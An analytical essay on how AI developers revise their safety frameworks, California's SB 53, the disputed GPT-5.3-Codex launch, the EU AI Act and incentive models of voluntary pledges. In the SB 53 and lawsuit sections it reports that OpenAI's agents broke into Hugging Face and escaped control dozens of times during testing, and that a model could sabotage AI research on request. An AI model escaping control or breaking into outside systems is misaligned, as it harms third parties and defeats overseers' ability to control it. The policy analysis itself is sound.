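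The change may also affect other companies. Karnofsky's essay discusses worries that Anthropic is signalling it would be first to defect from an industry-wide pause, and that regulators will take company promises less seriously. GovAI fears that competitors will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. But on balance it prefers honesty about a company's constraints to commitments that nobody will follow. That preference is reasonable if Anthropic would have broken the old promise, but nobody can know whether it would have, because Anthropic withdrew the promise before it was tested.

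One clear advantage of changing the rule early was that outsiders could argue about it before a particular model depended on it. But the change came later than it might seem. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had said it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached one of its research thresholds, the ability to do the job of an entry-level researcher. Reaching that threshold would have added only a modest immediate burden, because Anthropic already had ASL-3 security and was writing reports on the risk of sabotage. The next research threshold would have been much more demanding.

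### Clauses about competitors

OpenAI's April 2025 framework has a clause similar to Anthropic's old footnote. It applies when a rival develops or releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards.

| Policy | What allows weaker safeguards | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | A rival has passed a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so poses a serious risk to the world | Acknowledge the overall risk and invest significantly in making the case for US regulation |
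| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that a rival has such a model without comparable safeguards | Announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | No specific event is needed, because the policy requires delay only in the two situations above | If Anthropic relies on the argument that rivals create similar risks, publish an analysis of competitors and, where that argument plays a major role, get approval from the board and the trust |

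OpenAI's clause gives outsiders the most to check, because it requires a public announcement and a comparison with a particular rival. Its main weakness is that the least careful developer sets the minimum standard. If a rival released a dangerous model with almost no safeguards, OpenAI could reduce its own safeguards considerably and still be more protective. The clause also requires that the overall risk has not meaningfully increased, but OpenAI judges that itself.

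Meta's framework can have a similar effect without a special clause. Its thresholds refer to what a model would "uniquely enable". Once a rival releases a model with the same abilities, Meta could argue that its own model no longer enables anything unique. The safeguards would then weaken without any policy change to record in a change log.

Companies have good reason to consider competitors, since withholding information that anyone can get elsewhere does little for safety. That reason is much weaker for a model's tendency to act without permission, because a rival's unsafe agents do not make a company's own agents safer.

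### Rewriting at xAI and OpenAI

xAI weakened its numerical limits in two stages, and they deserve different judgements. Dropping the placeholder limits for capability benchmarks in 2025 was disappointing, but they had only ever been part of a draft. The two limits that xAI removed in June 2026 had been part of a framework in force, so that was the withdrawal of a commitment. It came four months after Anthropic's rewrite, but nothing shows that one influenced the other.

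OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework. This time the pressure was for stricter rules, because the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face the month before. An incident like this can lead a company to widen a commitment as well as weaken it.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the text of its new framework by early December. The April 2025 version is still the latest available to outsiders, so it is too soon to say whether the framework's scope has widened. In practice, OpenAI has already extended its monitoring and reviews to internal use. It should use the new framework to commit to these practices and specify what happens if a review finds a problem. Until then, OpenAI could narrow them again without amending its framework.

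### How to tell correction from weakening

A company should correct a rule that turns out to be wrong, but it and its critics may disagree about whether a change is an improvement. SaferAI, which rates these frameworks, called Anthropic's October 2024 rewrite a step backwards because it replaced exact thresholds and measures with more general descriptions. Anthropic described the same rewrite as a more flexible and nuanced approach.

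The most basic way to track changes to a commitment is a change log that shows what the company removed. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* does this well for the company's public goals by preserving each goal's original wording, the date Anthropic set it and its target date. The Responsible Scaling Policy's own log covers small revisions well, but it lists version 3.0 only as a comprehensive rewrite, with a link to the announcement. Anthropic's list of versions also includes marked-up comparisons for several minor updates but not for version 3.0.

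Readers also need reasons that address what the company gave up. Anthropic explained the February change at length and admitted that parts of its original plan had failed. Such reasons are still hard to judge because companies rarely state how much risk they accept.

Advance notice matters because objections are most useful before a decision takes effect. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to publish any change before it took effect. Version 3.0 lets Anthropic publish a change on the day it takes effect, and Anthropic announced version 3.0 itself on the day it took effect. A month's notice would have let staff, customers and outside researchers respond while Anthropic could still revise the text.

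Finally, someone other than the people under pressure should approve the change. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This is better than leaving the decision to the team that wants to launch a model. But the chief executive is also responsible for the launch schedule, and the trust has no veto over the policy. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust the power to approve outside reviewers. It could also require the trust's approval for any change that weakens a safeguard.

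In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic narrowed the automated research threshold so that a model would not cross it if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but overall progress was steady or slowing. The reason is sensible, since the threshold is meant to detect progress that feeds on itself. But Anthropic made the change while its models were approaching the threshold, which would normally be grounds for suspicion. If the company has since declared the threshold met, as Techkoll reports, the narrower definition did not let it avoid that finding.

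### Are precise promises abandoned more often?

Anthropic's record makes exact promises look fragile:

| Exact promise | What Anthropic changed | Its reason |
|---|---|---|
| Run full evaluations after at most three months of improvements to a model | Six months (October 2024) | The shorter interval favoured frequent tests over good ones |
| Keep a sixfold safety buffer between tested models and a threshold | Informal estimates (October 2024) | The science could not support a precise buffer |
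| Define the tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one | Dropped (March 2025) | Thresholds do not fall neatly into levels |
| Protect ASL-3 weights from all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a state | Excluded all sophisticated insiders and all those working for a state (May 2025) | Few employees could steal a model, and jailbreaks were a likelier route to misuse |
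| Pause training if the required security is not ready | Delay only in certain competitive situations (February 2026) | One company's pause might not make the world safer |

Some of these changes followed a missed requirement. Anthropic extended the testing interval after missing it by three days, and dropped the sixfold buffer after running tests not designed to establish that buffer. It changed the insider rule in the same month it activated the ASL-3 safeguards. Each reason is plausible on its own, but every change in the table loosened the company's commitments.

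This list does not show that precise promises fail more often than vague ones. Vague promises rarely appear on such lists because a company can do less without changing the wording of its policy. If a policy requires "appropriate" testing, the company can halve its tests and still claim to comply. Companies can also drop vague promises almost unnoticed, as OpenAI apparently did with its 2023 commitment to keep searching for unknown risks.

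A fair comparison would start with every promise in a company's first framework. Researchers would rate each promise for precision before looking at what happened to it, then check both the later wording and the company's conduct. Without the check on conduct, a vague promise that the company ignored would count as having survived. Nobody appears to have done this for frontier developers.

Precise promises probably fail somewhat more often on paper than promises with vague terms like "appropriate", because an exact number or deadline can turn out to be wrong. Their failures are also easier to detect. When a company drops a precise promise, critics can quote the old text and ask for an explanation, as they did in February 2026. A company could make that explanation more credible by agreeing in advance that a weaker rule will not apply to any model already in training when it announces the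 change.

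## When law enforces a voluntary commitment

Until 2026, a developer that broke its own safety framework risked little more than damage to its reputation. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) now requires each large developer to write its own safety framework and allows the state to seek a fine if the developer breaks it.

Legally enforcing a company's own commitments suits a field in which companies know more than regulators. Legislators don't have to decide which test shows that a model could help build a biological weapon, because the company chooses the test and the state holds it to that choice. But this also lets the company largely decide what it can be punished for.

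### SB 53 step by step

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). It works as follows:

1. Coverage: a frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It counts as a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.
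2. Framework: a large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk. This means a risk that a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
3. Reports: every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. It must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Large developers also send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models.
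4. Breach: a large developer breaks the law if it fails to publish a required document or report an incident, makes a materially false or misleading statement about its risks or its compliance, or fails to follow its own framework.
5. Penalty: the fine depends on how serious the violation is, up to $1 million each. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for it.

The law requires the framework to cover certain topics, including the company's capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators, the security of its model weights, and the risks from using models internally. The law also protects employees who report dangers, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains.

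Under SB 53, a company can change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. The law therefore penalises a company for breaking its framework, but not for relaxing it beforehand. Even if Anthropic's promise to pause had been part of a framework under this law, the company could have withdrawn it in February 2026 by publishing an explanation, as it did.

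Enforcing the law also takes technical expertise. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, by Hirst and Hossain, reports that California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". His office will need them, because the first public allegation under the law depended on a technical question that even OpenAI could not answer with confidence.

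### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs software. It was the first launch that the company treated as High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had skipped safeguards the framework required and had therefore broken California's SB 53, but OpenAI denied the allegation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

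The dispute concerned the safeguards against misalignment that OpenAI's framework called for before large-scale internal deployment of models at the High cyber threshold. OpenAI had installed safeguards against hackers misusing the model. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring conversations, and asking heavy users of its riskier abilities to verify their identity.

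The two sides disagreed about whether High cyber capability alone was enough to require these safeguards. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when that capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy.

| | The Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the safeguards | High cyber capability | High cyber capability together with long-range autonomy |
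| What would prove a breach | OpenAI used a High model widely inside the company without the safeguards | The same, plus evidence that the model had long-range autonomy |
| Result for GPT-5.3-Codex | Probably a breach | No breach, if OpenAI judged the model's autonomy correctly |

The Midas Project's reading is more natural, because a safeguard listed beside a threshold normally applies to every model that reaches it. OpenAI's reading has some support elsewhere in the framework, where OpenAI describes the danger as a combination of cyber skill and autonomy. OpenAI called its wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him, and that OpenAI should have followed its plan or updated it before the release.

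On the stricter reading, OpenAI would have had trouble defending itself. It monitored its employees' use of the model only asynchronously, so the monitor could detect a harmful action but not stop it. The company acknowledged that this monitoring would not be adequate for the internal safeguards report described in its framework.

In OpenAI's interpretation, the case depends on how autonomous the model was. The company had no robust test or threshold for long-range autonomy, so it relied on expert judgement and on proxies such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. It concluded that the model had not shown long-range autonomy.

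OpenAI's system card also contains evidence against the company's denial. The model completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with 8 for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that its performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that it was very good at sabotaging AI research when told to, though it rarely deceived anyone covertly. None of this proves that the model could carry out a long harmful project on its own initiative, but it makes that more plausible than OpenAI's denial suggested.

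OpenAI also applied different standards of proof to GPT-5.3-Codex's cybersecurity and autonomy. It treated the model as High for cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but for autonomy it treated the absence of evidence as enough to leave the safeguards off. If it had applied the cautious standard to autonomy too, it would probably have needed the safeguards even on its own reading.

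Nolan reported that the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. There is no known official finding on whether OpenAI broke the law. The disputed wording is still in OpenAI's public framework.

A more precise clause could have settled most of this before the launch. For example, OpenAI could have promised that no more than 50 employees would use a High cyber model until a monitor could block dangerous actions as they happened. If it wanted an exception for less autonomous models, it could have specified the test, the passing score, and what would happen if the result was uncertain. The Attorney General would then have needed only usage records and a test result to check compliance.

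SB 53 doesn't specify how a court should interpret an unclear framework. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, and applying that rule here would favour the Midas Project's view. But a framework is not a contract, and courts can be reluctant to punish a company for breaking a rule whose meaning was uncertain. A company that expects this reluctance has a reason to word its framework loosely.

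Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. OpenAI could lawfully have amended its framework before the release and explained why, but that would have meant announcing a weaker rule just as it launched its most capable cyber model.

### Why California turned to older laws

California's first major lawsuit over a frontier developer's safety practices rests partly, and perhaps entirely, on laws other than SB 53. In September 2026, the state opened a formal investigation into the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It then served a subpoena, which the California Attorney General announced in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), and sued on November 16. The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties,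 and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53.

The first claim still concerns promises. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models under strict control and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that agents had already escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, so it can apply to a misleading blog post as well as a formal framework. The state might also be able to use it to treat a breach of SB 53 as an unlawful practice.

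A company could lose on the public nuisance claim even if it had never published a safety commitment. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, California argues that unsafe testing exposed a large number of people to harm, and that this harm outweighs the testing's social value.

SB 53 fits the Hugging Face case poorly. Most of its categories of critical safety incident involve death or injury, and this break-in is not known to have physically hurt anyone. OpenAI's framework also did not clearly require safeguards against misalignment during a test or training run. SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework, so the state has little to enforce if the company has promised little about a risk.

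The older law allows smaller fines, up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant. The state would need to prove 400 violations by one defendant to match the $1 million maximum for a single violation of SB 53. But the total could rise quickly if a court counted a separate violation for each person who received a misleading statement. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It is also seeking a court order requiring the company to change its practices, which could matter more than any fine.

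The allegations are serious, but no court has tested them. The state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though these were incidents the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI's spokesperson told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a problem every major laboratory has identified. Even if that is true, it would not excuse a misleading assurance about OpenAI's own tests.

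California has also obtained safety promises through negotiation. In October 2025, after investigating OpenAI's plan to restructure, Attorney General Bonta said he had won concessions that would ensure "safety will be prioritized" (*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). His summary doesn't define what counts as prioritizing safety. A state with this much bargaining power could ask for specific safeguards and deadlines instead.

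### The EU, New York and Illinois

The European Union relies less on what a company chooses to promise, because its AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A company can show compliance by signing the Code of Practice, whose safety chapter turns these duties into ten commitments. A company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it meets the same duties.

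Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties with fines. It can also demand documents, evaluate a model, and require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market. The Commission must take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

A European regulator could therefore challenge a weak framework even if the company had followed it fully. In California, the Attorney General would have to show that the framework left out required content or that the company had misled people. Meta, which refused to sign the Code, must still comply with the Act but has given up the simplest way to show that it does.

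| Law | What binds the company | Maximum fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Its own framework, plus duties to publish, report incidents and avoid misleading statements | $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 |
| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | Duties in the Act, which signatories can show they meet by following the Code | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fines possible since August 2, 2026 |
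| New York's RAISE Act | Duties to publish a safety framework and report incidents | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | January 1, 2027 |

The difference in fines is large. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the European maximum is €600 million. Even for the smallest company that California treats as large, with annual revenue just over $500 million, a $1 million fine is about 0.2% of revenue. But the Commission's powers are only four months old, so it is too early to judge how readily it will use them.

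New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident after determining that one has occurred, compared with California's usual 15 days. The state is also creating an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. The office could help with unclear frameworks, because officials who read them regularly can ask about a vague clause before a dispute over a launch.

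Illinois's SB 315 instead requires annual independent audits from 2028. METR reviews Anthropic only when the company invites it, whereas a legally required audit happens every year, even if the company disliked the last one. The audits' value will depend on how much access auditors get and whether a company can replace an auditor who criticises it.

State laws may not last in their present form. Bonta's office says it has opposed three federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI. If Congress overrode these laws, a framework written to satisfy them could become purely voluntary again.

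### Do companies promise less when the law can hold them to it?

A lawyer preparing a framework under SB 53 has a reason to remove or weaken any commitment that the company might fail to keep. For example, the lawyer might change a promise to test each model every three months into a promise to test "regularly". The company might still test every three months, but it would no longer risk a fine if a test were late.

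The fines alone give developers only a weak incentive to avoid precise promises. If a precise promise has a 10% chance of being broken in a given year, and the state has a 50% chance of detecting the breach and winning the maximum fine of $1 million, the expected cost is 0.1 × 0.5 × $1 million = $50,000 a year, which is trivial for a frontier developer. Legal fees, bad publicity and court-ordered changes are more likely to influence the wording. However, fines this small also don't give developers much reason to keep the precise promises they make.

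Anthropic's behaviour may offer some evidence. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law. It covers cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, and the risk that a model sabotages work or escapes control. It also describes tiers for assessing what models can do, how the company protects model weights, and how it responds to incidents. Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document that could go beyond legal requirements or differ from them.

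The split probably makes a promise found only in the voluntary policy harder to enforce. The Attorney General could not simply argue that Anthropic had departed from its legal framework, and would have to show that the company had misled people about its risks or practices. The split may reflect caution about liability, but there are also more ordinary explanations. SB 53 requires particular content, and a legal document benefits from stable wording, while Anthropic has revised its voluntary policy five times in 2026.

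The separation could even protect ambitious promises. If every goal on Anthropic's safety roadmap carried a possible fine, the company would probably publish fewer goals or easier ones. It reported falling short on its October alignment goal, and it might have been less candid if it had risked a fine by doing so. The drawback is that the public has to know which promises are legally binding, and few readers will compare two long documents to find out.

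OpenAI made a similar split when it announced its Frontier Governance Framework three months after the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. The Midas Project had based its allegation in that dispute on the Preparedness Framework. The new document may make such an allegation harder to bring, although OpenAI also needed a document that covered European duties.

xAI's removal of its two numerical limits in June 2026 fits the worry about liability most closely. Once SB 53 took effect, a model that exceeded either limit could have exposed xAI to a fine. The timing does not prove the motive, since xAI made other parts of its framework firmer in the same revision.

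European officials may see numbers that OpenAI and xAI do not publish, so some precision may have moved out of public view rather than disappeared. The officials could still use those numbers to restrain the companies, but groups such as the Midas Project could no longer spot a breach themselves.

### Minimum content and audits

The main reply to this worry is that the law limits how empty a company can make its framework. SB 53 lists topics the framework must cover, so a developer cannot avoid liability by leaving out its thresholds or the security of its model weights. But the law mostly requires a company to describe its approach to each topic, so a developer could cover them all in language too vague to test.

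The EU Code sets a higher minimum by requiring measurable tiers. A US state could do the same without choosing the numbers itself. For each threshold, the state could require the company to name the test, the result that triggers action, the safeguard that must follow, and the person who decides. A company could still choose a weak limit, but it would have to do so openly.

The rule against misleading statements adds some protection, because a company takes a legal risk if it describes its practices as stricter than they are. SB 53 exempts statements that a company makes in good faith and that are reasonable in the circumstances, which is fair to a company that makes an honest mistake. The rule does little about vagueness, since it is very hard to prove that a sentence such as "we take safety seriously" is false.

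Audits can help with vague wording if auditors have to report it. An auditor who only checks compliance might approve a framework that promises "appropriate" monitoring because the company did some monitoring. A better rule would require the auditor to publish a list of every clause that was too unclear to check, and to see the next year whether the company had clarified them. For GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor reading the framework in January could have asked whether the safeguards depended on autonomy, and OpenAI would have had to answer before the model was ready to launch.

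Legislators could also set lighter penalties for breaking extra promises than for breaking required ones. A developer that missed a target beyond the legal minimum might owe the public a prompt explanation and a plan to correct the failure, with fines reserved for concealment or repeated breaches. Companies would then have less reason to delete their best commitments but would still face consequences for ignoring them.

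## What incentive theory and other industries' programmes show

A company that risks a fine or bad publicity for missing a safety limit will probably work harder on whatever the limit measures. But it may not become safer, because it may take the staff and computing power from safety tasks that nobody measures. Economists have modelled this trade-off, and voluntary environmental programmes can help test the model because American factories must report their pollution to a public register whether or not they have promised to reduce it.

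### Rewarding one task out of two

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked how an employer should pay someone with several duties when the employer can measure only some of them. One of their examples is a school that pays teachers according to pupils' test scores. This gives teachers a reason to spend more time on the basic skills in the tests and less on curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Although the pay makes teachers work harder, pupils may end up worse off than under a fixed salary.

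A small example shows when this happens. An AI developer divides its effort between a measured task, *m*, such as running the tests named in its commitment, and an unmeasured task, *u*, such as looking for dangers that nobody has listed. It chooses the amounts that maximise

m + u + bm − m²/2 − u²/2 − kmu

The first two terms reflect that the company values both tasks somewhat even without outside pressure. The reward *b* is what it gains from a narrow commitment for each extra unit of measured work, for instance through good publicity or a lower risk of a fine. The squared terms mean that each task becomes more costly as the company does more of it. *k* describes how the tasks affect each other. If *k* is positive, they compete, as they would if the same engineers did both.

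At the best choice, one more unit of either task brings in exactly as much as it costs:

m + ku = 1 + b

u + km = 1

Solving these two equations gives

m = (1 + b − k) / (1 − k²)

u = (1 − k − kb) / (1 − k²)

Let *k* be 0.5 and total safety be *m* + *wu*, where *w* is how much a unit of unmeasured work contributes compared with a unit of measured work.

| Reward b | Measured work m | Unmeasured work u | Safety if w = 1 | Safety if w = 2 | Safety if w = 3 |
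|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2.00 | 2.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 2.00 | 2.33 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The measured work triples as the reward rises from 0 to 1, so the company would look much better on any scorecard that counted only *m*. Whether it is safer depends on *w*. Every unit of *m* that the reward adds takes away *k* units of *u*, so the reward improves safety only if *w* is below 1/k, which is 2 here. At *w* = 3, the company with the most impressive test programme is the least safe of the three. (A reward above 1 would add measured work without further loss, but only because the company has already abandoned the other task.)

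The same cutoff follows from Holmstrom and Milgrom's general formula for the best reward when the employer cannot measure the other task. In this example, the numerator becomes 1 − *wk*, which is zero when *w* is 2. If the worker dislikes risk, the denominator grows with the noise in the measurement, so a noisy test justifies a weaker reward than an accurate one, even if the tasks don't compete.

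In some cases it is best to offer no reward for performance. Homeowners rarely write penalties for lateness into renovation contracts, although delays are common and disruptive, whereas commercial construction contracts often include them. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that this is because commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality, while a homeowner who penalised lateness might get a quick but careless job. They prove that a fixed fee is best if the job is worthless without the unmeasured work, the measured and unmeasured work draw on the same limited attention, and the contractor will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus.

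All of this reverses if the tasks support each other. With *k* at −0.5, raising the reward from 0 to 1 increases *m* from 2 to 3.33 and *u* from 2 to 2.67. This could happen if a developer built a good automated system to find jailbreaks for one filter and then used it to look for other problems. A narrow commitment would then improve safety no matter how important the unmeasured work was. Researchers can't tell from the theory which case is more common, so they have to estimate *k* from evidence.

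An auditor who can see some of the unmeasured work could also reduce the harm from competing tasks by rewarding that work a little. In the example, unmeasured work (*u*) stays at its original level if its reward is *k* times the reward for measured work (*b*). If *b* is 0.5, a reward of 0.25 for *u* keeps *u* at 0.67, while measured work (*m*) still rises to 1.17. A broad commitment can therefore be useful even if outsiders check the broad part less strictly than the numerical part, provided they do check it.

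Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that an employer should put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another, with stronger incentives for the first. A developer could have separate teams for threshold tests and open-ended searches, although managers could still move money and staff between them. An employer can also make competing work less attractive. Anthropic does something like this by waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for capabilities research, since staff can use the model for safety research in the meantime.

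Some evidence on pay fits the model. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on electronics companies, many of which used their own sales staff in some districts and independent representatives in others. The best predictor of using their own staff was how hard it was to measure each person's sales. But a company deciding how to keep a safety promise differs from a salesperson on commission because it has many managers with different aims and may have written the promise itself.

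### Safety pledges in a race

The multitask model covers one company at a time, but AI developers compete, and a company that takes safety seriously may lose to one that doesn't. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models whether pledges can help in such a race.

Two developers race towards a large prize, such as market dominance. In each round, a safe developer pays for precautions and advances one step. An unsafe developer skips them and advances *s* steps, where *s* is more than 1. If the developers finish together, they share the prize. An unsafe winner has a probability *p* of suffering a disaster and losing everything it has gained.

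When the prize is much larger than the companies' other earnings, two careful developers do better than two careless ones if the disaster risk is above 1 − 1/s. However, careless developers tend to take over unless the risk is above 1 − 1/(3s), because a careless developer that races a careful one gets the whole prize. In the simulations *s* was 1.5, which gives three ranges:

- Below a 33% risk of disaster, both developers do better by racing without precautions.
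- Between 33% and 78%, both would do better if both were careful, but carelessness tends to win.
- Above 78%, developers choose precautions without any pledge.

Han and colleagues then let the developers pledge to be safe. A pledge takes effect only if both sides make it. A developer that breaks it can be punished by the other developer, or by an outside institution such as the European Union, and the punishment slows it down. The model has five strategies, here given plain names:

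| Strategy | Makes the pledge? | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcer | Yes | Takes precautions if the rival also pledges, and punishes a rival that breaks the pledge; otherwise races without precautions |
| Quiet pledger | Yes | Does the same as the enforcer but never punishes |
| Pledge-breaker | Yes | Always races without precautions |
| Open risk-taker | No | Always races without precautions |
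| Unpledged but careful | No | Always takes precautions |

The researchers simulated 100 players who tended to copy the more successful ones. Open risk-takers dominated when the risk was low, enforcers dominated in the lower part of the middle range, and players who were careful without a pledge dominated when the risk was high. Pledges thus led to the best outcome for the players in each range. Punishing all unsafe conduct, whether or not the player had pledged, did worse. If punishment was effective and lowered the punisher's own payoff only slightly, it suppressed risk-taking even where it was beneficial in the model. If punishment lowered the punisher's payoff a lot, much unsafe conduct remained in the middle range.

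The results depend on the sanction. In the simulations, punishment cut a pledge-breaker's speed from 1.5 steps a round to 0.5. In one version, punishing a rival also cut the enforcer's speed from 1 to 0.7, which left it faster than the rival. In another, the enforcer's speed fell to zero for that round, and some pledge-breakers survived. Han and colleagues suggest damaging a pledge-breaker's public reputation instead. With AI developers, this would work only if outsiders could tell that a developer had broken its promise.

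Enforcers also succeed because they take precautions only when the rival has pledged too, so a company can't gain an advantage by refusing to sign. OpenAI's clause about competitors with weaker safeguards follows a similar logic. With most frontier safety frameworks, however, a company publishes its own and is supposed to follow it whatever its rivals do.

The model leaves out several things that matter for AI. In it, every developer is either entirely safe or entirely unsafe, so it cannot be used to compare a narrow pledge with a broad one. The players know at once whether a rival has broken a pledge, whereas OpenAI and its critics still disagree about whether OpenAI broke its own framework with GPT-5.3-Codex. The version with pledges has only two players, although Han and colleagues say a larger number should give similar results.

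A more serious problem is that the model counts only what happens to the developers. With *s* at 1.5 and a 20% risk of disaster, two careless developers earn 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 times as much per round as two careful ones, so carelessness counts as the better outcome. If each disaster also harmed outsiders by as much as the prize was worth, the total would fall by 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 to 0.9, which is below the 1 from careful development, and precautions would be better for society. Where a disaster could kill thousands of people, the range in which society should welcome unsafe development would be far smaller than in the simulations. The model is therefore a poor reason to exempt companies that refuse to make pledges, though it does give a good reason to attach sanctions to the pledges companies make.

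### Three environmental programmes

Three programmes are fairly similar to the designs AI developers use. The table describes them as they worked when most of the research on them was done.

| Programme | Scope | What members agreed to do | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33/50, run by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), 1991 to 1995 | Narrow: 17 toxic chemicals | Contribute to national cuts of 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995, compared with 1988 | Anyone, using the public register |
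| Responsible Care, run by the US chemical industry's trade association from 1989 | Broad: codes of conduct that include reducing all pollutants | Put the codes into practice | The company itself, in a yearly assessment signed by its chief executive |
| ISO 14001, an international standard | Broad: a company's system for managing its effects on the environment | Run such a system, without a set limit on pollution | Outside auditors |

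The register is the Toxics Release Inventory, to which larger factories must report their releases of several hundred chemicals every year. Factories report their own figures, so the data contain errors. But members and non-members both have to report, which lets researchers compare them.

### The narrow design: 33/50

The EPA first wrote to the 600 companies with the largest releases of the 17 chemicals, and eventually invited more than 8,000. About 1,300 joined, and they accounted for over 60% of the 1988 releases. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, note that companies faced no penalty for refusing, dropping out or falling short. Although the programme had an exact national goal, the EPA didn't require any company to set a numerical target of its own.

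By the EPA's count, the country reached the 50% goal in 1994, a year early. *Is there Life after Death?* (Hoang, McGuire and Prakash, 2016) reports that members had cut their releases by 51% and non-members by 38%. These figures may overstate the programme's effect, because a company already planning large cuts had good reason to join and receive a certificate for them. The early baseline also gave companies credit for past cuts. A company that cut its releases by 30% between 1988 and 1990 would have been most of the way to the first target before the EPA sent its first letter.

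Companies also had other reasons to cut pollution. Before 33/50 existed, companies that featured prominently in an advertisement about major polluters immediately approached the EPA and promised to improve, according to Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation*.

Researchers tried early on to separate the programme's effect from companies' reasons for joining. Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied chemical companies and concluded that they had strong incentives to join: public recognition and the chance to avoid liabilities and compliance costs. Innes and Sam (2008) found that pollution fell and that members received lighter regulatory scrutiny. The EPA officially denied offering lighter scrutiny in return for joining. If members received it anyway, they gained something more substantial than certificates, and a similar programme without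 that reward might achieve less.

Later results were less favourable. Vidovic and Khanna found that joining the programme did not reduce releases, and they describe the result in Gamper-Rabindran (2006), *Did the EPA's voluntary industrial toxics program reduce emissions?*, as consistent with theirs. Gamper-Rabindran had no records for individual factories, so she had to assume that every factory owned by a member company took part.

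Vidovic and Khanna did have those records. They studied 2,034 factories owned by 197 publicly traded companies that had all joined. Of these factories, 126 had made their own commitment to the EPA and 1,908 had not. After accounting for each factory's earlier releases, its size and the pressure it faced from regulators, they found no statistically significant difference between the two groups.

Their comparison is strict, perhaps too strict. The 1,908 factories belonged to companies that had promised cuts, so head office may have told them to reduce their releases too. If so, the study would miss part of the programme's effect. It also had only 126 committed factories, which makes a small effect hard to detect. Vidovic and Khanna's own figures show how much depends on the comparison group:

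| Cut in releases of the 17 chemicals, 1991 to 1995 | Joined or committed | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly traded companies in the study | 42.4% | 43.6% |
| All companies in the EPA's data | 41.8% | 30.4% |
| Factories of the 197 member companies in the study | 46.3% | 42.8% |
| Factories of all member companies in the EPA's data | 52.3% | 39.5% |

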